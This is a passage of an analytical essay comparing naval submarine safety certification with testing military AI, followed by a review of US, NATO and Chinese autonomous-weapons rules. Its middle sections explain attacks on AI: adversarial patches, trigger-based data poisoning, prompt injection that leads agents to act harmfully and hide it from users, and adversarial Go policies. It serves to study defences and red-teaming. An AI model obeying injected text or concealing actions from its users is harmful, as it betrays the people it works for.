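The navy also divided the authority to approve a submarine. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. A third office audits both. Any of the three can stop certification until the others resolve its objection, so a manager who wants the ship back on time cannot decide alone to postpone work on the joints.

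This third office became independent only in 1985. By then two decades of success had made people complacent, and a review found that they were beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Until 1986 auditors examined individual ships but not the shipyards or headquarters. They now audit headquarters every two years as well.

### Losses before and after

Sullivan counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and Leveson counts 15. Cox (2018) explains in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that totals differ partly because the navy raised some boats and returned them to service. Either figure comes to about one loss every three years. Since 1963 the navy has lost one submarine, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification.

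Comparing SUBSAFE's record with the older average overstates the programme's effect, because early submarines were far more dangerous. Leveson's list has only three losses between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, or one every six years. At that rate the navy would have expected about eight losses in the next 50 years, and the chance of having at most one by luck is well under 1 percent. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, but better submarines may explain part of it.

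More direct evidence came in January 2005, when USS *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held, the emergency ballast system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

### USS Scorpion and the cost of waiting

By 1966 the new safety work was keeping submarines out of service. Bowdoin College's *The USS Scorpion* says this work took 36 months, compared with nine months for the work required before. Bradley (1999) writes in *Submiss* that a standard overhaul at the time took almost two years and cost more than $20 million. SUBSAFE also required high-quality components, which had made some critical parts scarce. The navy wanted its submarines back sooner because it was trying to match the Soviet fleet while fighting in Vietnam.

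The US Navy tried a shorter overhaul on USS *Scorpion*. The work took eight months and cost $3.2 million, most of it for the reactor. The navy postponed much of the SUBSAFE work and did not expect to certify the submarine fully until 1974. *Scorpion* left for the Mediterranean in February 1968 without a working emergency ballast system, and had 109 repair orders outstanding during the deployment. It sank in May, killing all 99 men aboard.

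Nobody has established why *Scorpion* sank. Sullivan says the evidence points to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, and Leveson considers an explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes most likely. Bradley doubts this because the wreckage contains nothing from the torpedo room, and he suspects flooding that reached the battery. The navy's court of inquiry concluded that the missing safety work played no part. The loss is therefore not evidence that certification saves submarines, but the navy's approval of the shorter overhaul only three years after *Thresher* shows how quickly the pressure to cut corners returned. The navy quietly dropped the idea after *Scorpion* was lost.

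The admirals were trying to avoid a real loss of available submarines. Suppose a submarine operates for four years between overhauls. It is available 84 percent of the time if each overhaul takes nine months, but only 67 percent if safety work extends the overhaul to two years. A fleet of 30 then has 20 submarines ready instead of 25. If the fleet with short overhauls lost one submarine to an accident every six years and replaced none, it would take more than 30 years to shrink to 20 ready submarines. Judged only by the number of submarines ready, the safety work appears to leave the fleet worse off for decades.

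That count leaves out the crews and the lost diving depth. The navy let uncertified submarines sail but restricted how deep they could go. *Scorpion* was limited to 500 feet under these rules, compared with 700 before *Thresher* sank, and leaking valves reduced the limit further to 300. Submarines use depth to hide and escape, so the navy was getting only part of the performance it had paid for. Certification restored the rest, so safety and military capability were complements in this case.

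Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Navy Spent $1.5 Billion Attack Subs Idling 61 Months* reports that maintenance delays were growing even though shipyards were already working above capacity. It does not say how much of the delay, if any, comes from SUBSAFE.

### Rickover's control of the reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 as a separate organisation for the navy's reactors and directed it for 34 years. It controls each reactor from research and design through crew training and operation to disposal. Engineers who approve a design remain responsible for it for the rest of their careers, so they gain little from a solution that lasts only a few years.

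NASA (2003) describes how the organisation keeps technical judgment at the top. Its director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the US military. Every manager has technical training, including the head of public communications. The director personally interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor, and crews train for more than a year before they qualify. Captains write to the director every three months, or monthly during maintenance, and the heads of field offices write every two weeks, so bad news can reach the director without passing through several layers of management. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers must look for objections themselves. The main contractors receive a fixed fee without bonuses, so they can't earn more by finishing early.

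By 2003 the navy had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years of operation in 210 ships without a reactor accident. This record does not prove that accidents are extremely rare, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 1,800 reactor-years. At that rate, the 103 reactors then in service would have an accident about every 17 years. The better reason for confidence is that engineers understand how reactors fail and design them so that several things must go wrong before the plant becomes unsafe, and so that the crew has time to respond.

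SUBSAFE depends on a separate safety office, whereas Naval Reactors makes safety part of every engineer's job and considers such an office largely unnecessary. Both arrangements worked, and in both, no one can overrule the engineers to meet a schedule. That shared feature probably matters more than the exact organisational structure.

### The Soviet fleet

The Soviet Union began building nuclear submarines in 1955, a year after the United States launched its first. Soviet designers traded safety for performance, according to The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* (2017). NKS, a Nordic nuclear safety research body, lists reactor accidents aboard K-8 in 1960 and aboard a missile submarine in 1961.

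The table shows some of the later accidents, along with an explosion aboard a diesel submarine in port. It combines accounts from the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, the reference publisher EBSCO, Warrior Maven's *The Real Danger of Russian Submarines* and The Moscow Times' *The Deadliest Submarine Accidents in Soviet and Russian History* (2024).

| Year | Submarine | What happened | Cost |
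|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | B-37 (diesel) | Fire in the torpedo compartment, then an explosion in port | 122 dead, submarine destroyed and its neighbour badly damaged |
| 1970 | K-8 | Two fires on the way back from an exercise | 52 dead, submarine sank |
| 1985 | K-431 | Reactor accident during refuelling | 49 of the clean-up crew showed symptoms of radiation sickness |
| 1986 | K-219 | Explosion on board in the Atlantic | Submarine sank |
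| 1989 | *Komsomolets* | Fire in the Norwegian Sea | 42 dead, submarine sank |
| 1989 | Unnamed | Burst pipe in the reactor | No deaths, submarine towed home |
| 2000 | *Kursk* | Sank during a naval exercise | 118 dead |

The table includes four nuclear submarines that sank, compared with two American ones. All four sank after *Scorpion*, during a period when the US Navy lost none. The contrast in reactor accidents is sharper. Warrior Maven counts ten Soviet submarines that had nuclear accidents and an eleventh in which a chain reaction started during refuelling.

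Accidents also took surviving submarines out of service. *Meltdown at Sea*, a press article in the CIA's files, cites a US Navy report of a Soviet missile submarine that lost all power off Newfoundland in 1982 and needed a tow home. Missile submarines rely on staying hidden, so it had no military value while it was being towed on the surface. The total time lost is hard to know because the Soviet navy concealed its accidents. It kept the details of K-8's sinking secret until 1991, which presumably also made it harder for other crews to learn from the accident.

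The fleets differed in more than safety practice. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States, and EBSCO links the accidents of the late 1980s to a general decline of the Soviet military after the war in Afghanistan. Despite its poor safety, the Soviet fleet remained enough of a threat that American admirals shortened *Scorpion*'s overhaul. The comparison supports only the conclusion that a rich country could accept strict rules and years of delay without falling behind a less careful rival.

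### How much of the model would work for AI

Leveson believes most of SUBSAFE could work in private industry, because private contractors already do much of the work. She is more cautious about copying organisations with good safety records in general. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that the organisations in the best-known studies had nearly complete knowledge of their technology, which changed slowly. The Space Shuttle was at the other extreme, with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems at any time and over 4,000 critical components. NASA was already studying SUBSAFE when it lost the shuttle *Columbia* in February 2003, but the study had started too recently to have changed much.

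Machine learning has more in common with the shuttle than with the submarine. Engineers can calculate the water pressure at any depth and use ultrasound to find a weak joint before it breaks. No equivalent test reliably finds the flaw in a neural network that will make a drone attack a tractor. A signed record of a pipe joint is valuable because engineers know that a joint made and tested that way will hold. A developer could keep similar records of a model's training data, its tests and the people who approved them, but those records would not show that the model will work as intended.

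Khlaaf and Myers West add that there is no agreed level of acceptable risk from AI. They reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails differently from people and less predictably.

AI's faster pace of change is another obstacle. A submarine takes about five years to build, and the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026) shows that the navy has been buying the same class since 1998. A force that adopted a new AI model every month would change models 60 times while a shipyard built one submarine. After a repair, the navy needs to recertify only the parts that workers disturbed, but retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, so testers cannot assume that any part of it is unchanged. Naval technology did change, though. Naval Reactors developed 27 plant designs in 55 years, and the navy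 revised its SUBSAFE criteria 37 times in their first 11 years.

The cost of certifying drone software may be less of a problem than the time it takes. A Virginia-class submarine costs about $5 billion, which makes years of inspection seem reasonable, while a small attack drone may cost $30,000. But every drone can run the same software. If certification cost $100 million and an army bought 100,000 drones, it would add $1,000 to the price of each.

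The navy could also dictate terms to its suppliers. The two laboratories that design its reactors work for nobody else, and many of its key suppliers depend heavily on its orders. A defence ministry has similar power over a company that makes only missile guidance. It has much less power over a company that sells a general-purpose model mostly to civilians, because that company can refuse a demanding contract and keep most of its customers.

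Submarine accidents kill the navy's own people, and designers and senior managers often ride along on sea trials, so those responsible for safety have a direct motive to prevent accidents. Few people who build a targeting model will ever be in the area where it is used. Friendly fire gives an army some of the same motive, but civilian deaths do so only indirectly. Even with its own crews dying, the navy lost submarines in accidents for nearly half a century before it created SUBSAFE.

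We can also learn little from the Cold War evidence about what happens once fighting starts. Dulac and colleagues observe that an aircraft carrier's crew can cancel flights in bad weather during peacetime, but in war they have to weigh safety against the needs of the campaign. Keeping a submarine in dock in 1967 weakened the American position against the Soviet Union but did not cause the loss of a battle.

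SUBSAFE's narrow scope is probably the easiest part to copy. An army could leave the neural network uncertified and certify only the parts that let a crew recover from the network's mistakes: the recall command, the limits on where and how long a drone may fly, and the mechanism that keeps its warhead safe. These can be ordinary hardware and software, which engineers know how to test. SUBSAFE already covers the computerised steering of newer submarines. The certificate would not cover whether the drone finds the right target, and it would be worthless if the network could override the certified parts.

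The army could copy the depth limits too, by letting an unproven drone fly only where there are no civilians or friendly troops, and extending the area as evidence accumulates. It would also have to watch for snow, smoke or new kinds of decoy that take the drone outside the conditions in which it was tested. That is harder than reading a submarine's depth from a gauge, because the drone's crew has no instrument that shows when this has happened.

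## Opponents who attack the AI itself

An enemy studies a new weapon and changes its methods in response, unlike a physical hazard such as water pressure, which at a given depth stays the same however well a shipyard prepares for it. If military AI has to keep working as the enemy adapts, robustness is part of performance, and no force can have capable AI without it. That would be a strong case that safety and capability complement each other. Whether it holds depends on how easily an enemy can find a model's weaknesses and how soon the owner can repair them.

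### Four kinds of attack

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each possible label. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate which small changes to the pixels lower the score for "tank" the most, make those changes, and repeat until another label scores highest. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. It may look the same as the original to a person.

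An army can change what appears in front of an enemy's camera, though it can seldom edit the pictures themselves. Decoys and camouflage nets have long fooled human observers, and patterns can now be computed to fool software. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to hide soldiers from both a drone's detection software and people watching its video. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes panels whose infrared pattern changes on command, so a vehicle could change its infrared appearance during a battle.

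Data poisoning happens before the model is finished. Suppose someone adds pictures to the training set that show trucks with a yellow square on the roof, all labelled "farm vehicle". The trained model still recognises ordinary trucks, and it passes its tests because no tester thinks to check for yellow squares. But it mislabels any truck that has one as a farm vehicle. The AI Now Institute warns that the AI supply chain gives outsiders new ways to alter training data and the parameters of finished models.

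Prompt injection works on language-model agents, which read documents and use software tools to carry out tasks. The model receives both its owner's orders and the documents as text, so it may obey a sentence in a document as if its owner had written it. An agent summarising captured emails, for example, could leave out a certain brigade because one of the emails contained an instruction to do so.

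### Average and worst cases

Testers usually measure average accuracy. Let a(x) be 1 if the model gets input x right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Average accuracy is then the expected value of a(x) over the inputs that testers think the model will meet:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,[\,a(x)\,].$$

An enemy can replace x with any input in a set R(x), such as the same truck under different paint or netting, and will pick the one that does the most harm. Accuracy under attack is therefore

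$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{x' \in R(x)} a(x')\Big],$$

which can be far lower.

Suppose a detector recognises trucks in 95 out of 100 possible paint schemes. It scores 95 percent against trucks painted at random. An enemy who captures a drone carrying the detector can test the schemes one by one, and will find one that fools it after about 17 tries on average. If the enemy then paints all its trucks that way, the detector scores zero. Raising the detector's average accuracy until only one scheme fools it lengthens the search to about 50 tries, but the detector still scores zero once the enemy finds and uses that scheme.

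Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how AI can fail under variations that a person would expect not to matter. In peacetime these variations arise by chance, so testers may rarely or never see them.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a good test of whether very high average performance protects against a determined opponent. KataGo, a freely available program that trained by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They could run a copy of KataGo's neural network on any position, but did not use its internal parameters.

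Researchers trained an adversary that tricked the Go program KataGo into ending games early. Its training used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. After blocking that trick, the researchers trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to leave a large ring of its own stones open to capture. This adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 percent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet it lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat several other leading programs.

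Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences.

| Defence | Games lost to the original ring attack | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practise on positions from the known attack | None | Up to 92% |
| Train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds | A few percent | 81% |
| Use a different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

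Every defence stopped or nearly stopped the attack it was built for, but failed against an attacker that had time to train against the defended program. The attacker that won 81 percent of its games used less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. The nine rounds did help, because the same attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender searched eight times as many positions. But the attacker from the last round still won 42 percent against a defender that searched far more deeply than that.

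Go should be an easy game in which to defend an AI, because the attacker can only place stones or pass and the AI plays far better than any human. Tseng and colleagues suggest that attackers still have the advantage. If that is also true of weapons, a state may get more for its money by attacking a rival's AI than by protecting its own, which would weaken the military incentive to make AI robust.

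A Go attacker can play unlimited practice games against a copy of its victim, though, while an enemy army usually has no copy to practise on. Keeping a model secret therefore gives some protection, but that protection can be lost if the enemy recovers an intact drone carrying the model. Secrecy is also incomplete protection because the ring attack sometimes beat programs that the attacker had never practised against.

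### Printed patterns and aerial cameras

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns that hide cars from a camera overhead. They had full access to the detector, the widely used program YOLOv3, and adjusted each pattern to lower the detector's confidence score for the car. They also steered the patterns away from colours that a printer can't reproduce. One pattern, the size of a large poster, went on the car's roof, and another lay in strips on the ground around the car.

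When the researchers digitally pasted the roof pattern into images, the detector's score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 56 to 6. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20. So most of the drop came from covering the roof at all, and an ordinary tarpaulin might have a similar effect.

The field results come from three real cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. Woo and Lee credit these results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the results may not be new. Above the street, the roof pattern cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. Above the car park, it cut confidence to 21 percent in shade, but only to 51 and 75 percent in two tests in the sun. The strips on the ground reduced confidence the most in the computer tests but less than the roof pattern outdoors, probably because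 small errors in placement or viewing angle spoiled the effect.

These tests show that the attack can work outside a computer, but not how well it would work in a war. The detector dates from 2018, and the attackers knew everything about it. Other studies are even less realistic, such as *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which used 1:24 scale model cars in its real-world tests. Testers of the Sparrow missile made a similar mistake when they fired at drones that did not turn. Those tests made the missile look better than it was, while the attack tests may make the attacks look more dangerous than they are.

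### Hidden instructions

Evidence on prompt injection is stronger, because researchers can attack the same models that customers use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Participants planted text in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. They had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, show no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, the agent marked an urgent message as read and left it out of its summary.

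The contest drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5 percent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries, if the tries are independent. However, the contestants saw the whole conversation in advance, which an enemy normally would not.

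More capable models were only slightly more robust, and the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. This suggests that a force doesn't automatically get robustness by buying the most capable model.

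Robustness has improved greatly since then. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model against a group of defenders that learned at the same time, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. None of the successful human attacks from the contest worked when replayed on GPT-5.6. One class of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own thoughts. GPT-5.1 resisted hard examples of this attack 5 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for GPT-5.6.

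GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest tests, which used strong attacks and types of task that the team had kept out of training. It resisted between just over half and 89 percent of these attacks, although noise in the grading kept any model from a perfect score. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". Training the attacker also took about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the equivalent stage of training its recent commercial models. A company or an army in a race could have used that computing power to make its AI more capable, so this is a trade-off even if the result is a more valuable product.

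A different approach is to limit what a deceived agent can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences with an attacker that keeps rewording its text until something gets through. Filters that look for malicious text are at a disadvantage because the attacker can always reword the text in response. The defences that held up best restricted where an agent could get the details of an action. A planning agent built this way could take target coordinates from an authenticated sensor but never from the body of a message. This approach assumes that the neural network will sometimes be wrong, much as the submarine programme focused on the parts that let a crew recover.

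### Excalibur in Ukraine

The clearest field case involves a weapon without any machine learning. Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers to its target by GPS. Russia jams GPS signals, which is also an attack on a weapon's inputs. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of Western weapons' performance, written between autumn 2023 and April 2024. According to these, more than half of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, and within months the rate fell below 10 percent.

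If each shell has a 50 percent chance of hitting, a gun crew needs four shells for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. If each has a 10 percent chance, the crew needs 22. Both figures assume that the shells fail independently, which they probably don't, because shells fired at the same place pass through the same jamming.

The assessments blamed jamming, with caveats. Ukraine fired far fewer shells later in the period and often could not see where they landed, so the true rate is uncertain. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and nobody could explain why. Excalibur was also harder to use than an ordinary shell, which gave crews another reason to avoid it.

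Ukraine stopped using Excalibur, and the United States stopped supplying it. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of another adapted weapon that troops in a war like Ukraine's will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside". That supports the claim that soldiers won't use a weapon they distrust.

The JDAM, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, fared differently. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* says the kit grew out of lessons from the 1991 Gulf War, in which GPS performed superbly. Ukraine received JDAMs in February 2023, and their accuracy dropped within weeks. The manufacturer supplied a version more resistant to jamming in May. Russia increased its jamming over the summer and hit rates reached a low in July, but they stayed above 60 percent for much of the year. Ukraine also began destroying known jammers with drones before firing its guided rockets.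 The American GBU-39 bomb, which arrived in November 2023, hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time.

Robustness mattered a great deal once Russia had adapted. Before that, Excalibur gave Ukraine several months of accurate fire, and guided rockets destroyed ammunition depots and command posts during the first year of the war. A fragile weapon can therefore be very useful against an enemy that has not yet learned to defeat it. The claim that no force can have capable AI without robustness is too strong for short wars and unprepared enemies, but much more convincing for a long war against a state like Russia.

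### Testing by attack

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has run two programmes on attacks against AI. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which paid researchers to develop defences, along with shared software for comparing them. In March 2025 it opened bidding for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which aims to attack whole vehicles.

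SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme lasts 24 months and includes repeated exercises against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield settings. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, wants to learn how an enemy could combine several methods. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. Fooling several sensors is harder than fooling one camera, because a printed pattern probably won't deceive a laser scanner. The red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much secrecy helps. Kitware, an American software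 company, has a $4 million contract to develop the physical attacks.

DARPA's *SABER*, an outline of the programme, states that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". This also applies to data poisoning, which DARPA lists only as a theoretical risk. The Pentagon was therefore preparing to field systems within one to three years without knowing how easily an enemy could fool them. If military demand for robustness were as strong as its supporters think, the department would presumably have built such a red team earlier.

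### The price of robustness

Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate when nobody is attacking. According to Tseng and colleagues, this tradeoff is not fundamental in Go but may be in image classification. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 95 percent of normal vehicles and 10 percent of those with an adversarial pattern, while a robust one finds 85 percent and 60 percent. The robust detector finds more vehicles overall if more than one in six carry the pattern.

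The enemy decides how many vehicles carry the pattern. If it costs no more than a poster, the enemy will put it on every vehicle, and the choice is then between a detector that finds 10 percent of them and one that finds 60 percent. A force that expects a capable enemy with time to prepare should therefore judge a detector mainly by its score under attack. Against an insurgent group that can't design such patterns, the ordinary detector may be the better choice.

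Robustness against enemies also doesn't guarantee obedience, since a drone that no decoy can fool might still ignore its own crew's recall command.

Quick repairs might replace some of this robustness. If an enemy needs A days to find a new attack after each repair, and the owner needs D days to repair the model again, the system is vulnerable for

$$\frac{D}{A + D}$$

of the time. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. If time followed the same ratio, the defender would be vulnerable only about 5 percent of the time. For the JDAM, each side seems to have needed roughly two months, which gives a figure closer to half.

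Repairs also don't always keep up with attacks. In an experiment in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attackers and defenders of driving and humanoid robots took turns revising their programs for eight generations. The defenders regained ground several times, but some attacks kept working, and in the later rounds the attackers began to target the defences themselves.

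An owner can start a repair only after noticing the attack. Ukrainian gunners could often see their shells miss, but the user of an agent that leaves one brigade out of a summary sees nothing wrong. A poisoned detector's mistakes may also look like ordinary errors. Each repair changes a model that testers have already approved, so the owner must either test it again, which makes D longer, or field it untested.

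An enemy can also keep its best attack secret until war begins. If Iran had secretly had a way to blind American targeting software in 2026, a repair as slow as the JDAM's would have arrived after the 38-day campaign ended.

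## What the United States, NATO and China say they require

The United States, NATO and China all say publicly that military AI must be reliable and that people must be able to stop it. If they mean this, each has a reason to test its systems whatever its rivals do. But they may share only the vocabulary, in which case a state that tests carefully can't assume that the other side does the same. Published texts show what a government has promised to check, who does the checking and when officials may skip it, but they don't show how an army behaves.

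### The American principles

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five principles for military AI: it must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) reproduces them. A reliable system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and its users can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

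Because the reliability requirement covers only defined uses, a drone that would fail in snow still counts as reliable if those uses don't include flying in snow. Preventing that failure then depends on commanders refusing to send it out in those conditions.

"Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI," Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. That is nearly true of reliability and governability, but less obviously true of the equitable principle, under which the department takes steps to minimise unintended bias. For example, a targeting model that makes most of its mistakes in one kind of neighbourhood can still help win a battle. The six tenets that the Pentagon later derived from its principles have little legal force. The official who directed a GAO review of them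 told NPR, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), that they were a memo, not a department instruction.

### How Directive 3000.09 would treat a drone

Directive 3000.09 has more force and much more detail. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The drone that looks for armoured vehicles on its own after launch is therefore an autonomous weapon, because "any armoured vehicle" is an even broader category than a model of tank.

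Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one.

As an autonomous weapon meant for attack, the drone needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Before fielding, they must verify that:

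- the weapon meets the directive's requirements for realistic tests and deactivation procedures;
- someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures;
- lawyers have reviewed it;
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time.

Under the reprogramming requirement, safety depends partly on how quickly a force can correct errors. A force that takes months to correct a targeting error, as the US Navy did with its torpedoes, would have trouble meeting the requirement.

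The directive gives no figure for how reliable a weapon must be. The department left "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the under secretary for research to oversee, and asks for tests to a standard that fits the harm an unintended attack could do. This is sensible, since a jammer and a bomber shouldn't face the same test, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of officials who may be under pressure to approve weapons.

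Updates raise a similar problem, because a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. If the drone received a new model every month and each one counted as substantially different, the same three officials would have to approve it for fielding 12 times a year. Officials will be tempted to call most updates minor. Even if they do, testers must check that an update has not weakened critical safety features.

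Some autonomous weapons need no senior review, including systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and can step in. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, the kind of system that killed three coalition airmen in 2003, seems to qualify. The exemption is reasonable for mass missile attacks, and exempt weapons must still be tested. But it means that senior officials give their closest attention to new offensive weapons rather than to defensive systems like the Patriot.

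### The waiver and the missing record

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The separate testing requirements formally still apply, but a waiver removes the step at which officials outside the programme check whether the testing was good enough.

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The law also applies to any successor to the directive, so a rewrite would not remove the duty. The law does not let Congress stop a waiver, and in a war as short as the 38-day campaign against Iran, the notice could arrive when most of the fighting was over.

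It is hard to know how demanding the review is in practice. In 2019, seven years after the department first issued the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or officials had waived it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons, the Pentagon declined to comment. The review may have discouraged engineers from proposing risky designs, but the public record can't show whether it did.

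The standard for human control is also loose. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department has never defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The directive allows offensive autonomous weapons if officials approve them, though many people assume it bans them.

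### NSPM-11 and the revision

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, replacing a memorandum that President Biden had issued in October 2024. In the new memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption, but keeps the demand that AI in national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It orders standard testing methods within 120 days and tells agencies to prioritize research on these four properties if Congress provides the money. It also accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", so the US government does not believe that its rivals share its standards.

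NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update must account for fast-changing AI capabilities and respect the chain of command. The order does not require the Pentagon to tighten or loosen its tests. An earlier Pentagon order, which required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, had implied that the department would reconsider existing restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

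Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the short deadline on military grounds. In a letter that DefenseScoop obtained and reported in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which a host country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. By his argument, a force has a selfish reason to protect foreign civilians, at least where it needs their government's permission to operate.

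The revision was still pending on 24 July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. NSPM-11 also provided for a classified annex, so some rules may have changed in secret. The 2023 text is still the best guide to what the department requires.

The Pentagon is building an organisation that the 2023 directive does not provide for. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for drones and robots should begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange". The mission statement mentions neither reliability nor control. This omission matters because the directive does not clearly require the new command to test what it builds. It assigns design and testing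 to the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command gets the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants, a revision of the directive should add it to that list.

### NATO's version

NATO adopted six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its wording on reliability and governability closely follows the American wording. The alliance kept the principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024, and added a plan for a network of testing facilities and methods across its members.

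NATO buys few weapons itself, so its members have to do most of the testing. The 2021 text therefore allows certification through either NATO or national procedures. The testing plan is a sign that members want common evidence about one another's systems, but NATO can't stop a member from fielding a weapon that falls short.

### China's two categories of weapon

China set out its general position on military AI in a December 2021 paper. It urged states to improve the technology's safety, reliability and controllability, to keep weapons under human control, and to make sure people can suspend or stop them at any time. It also asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, a request fairly clearly aimed at the United States.

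In 2022 China gave the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons a paper that divided such weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

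An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if it stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war.

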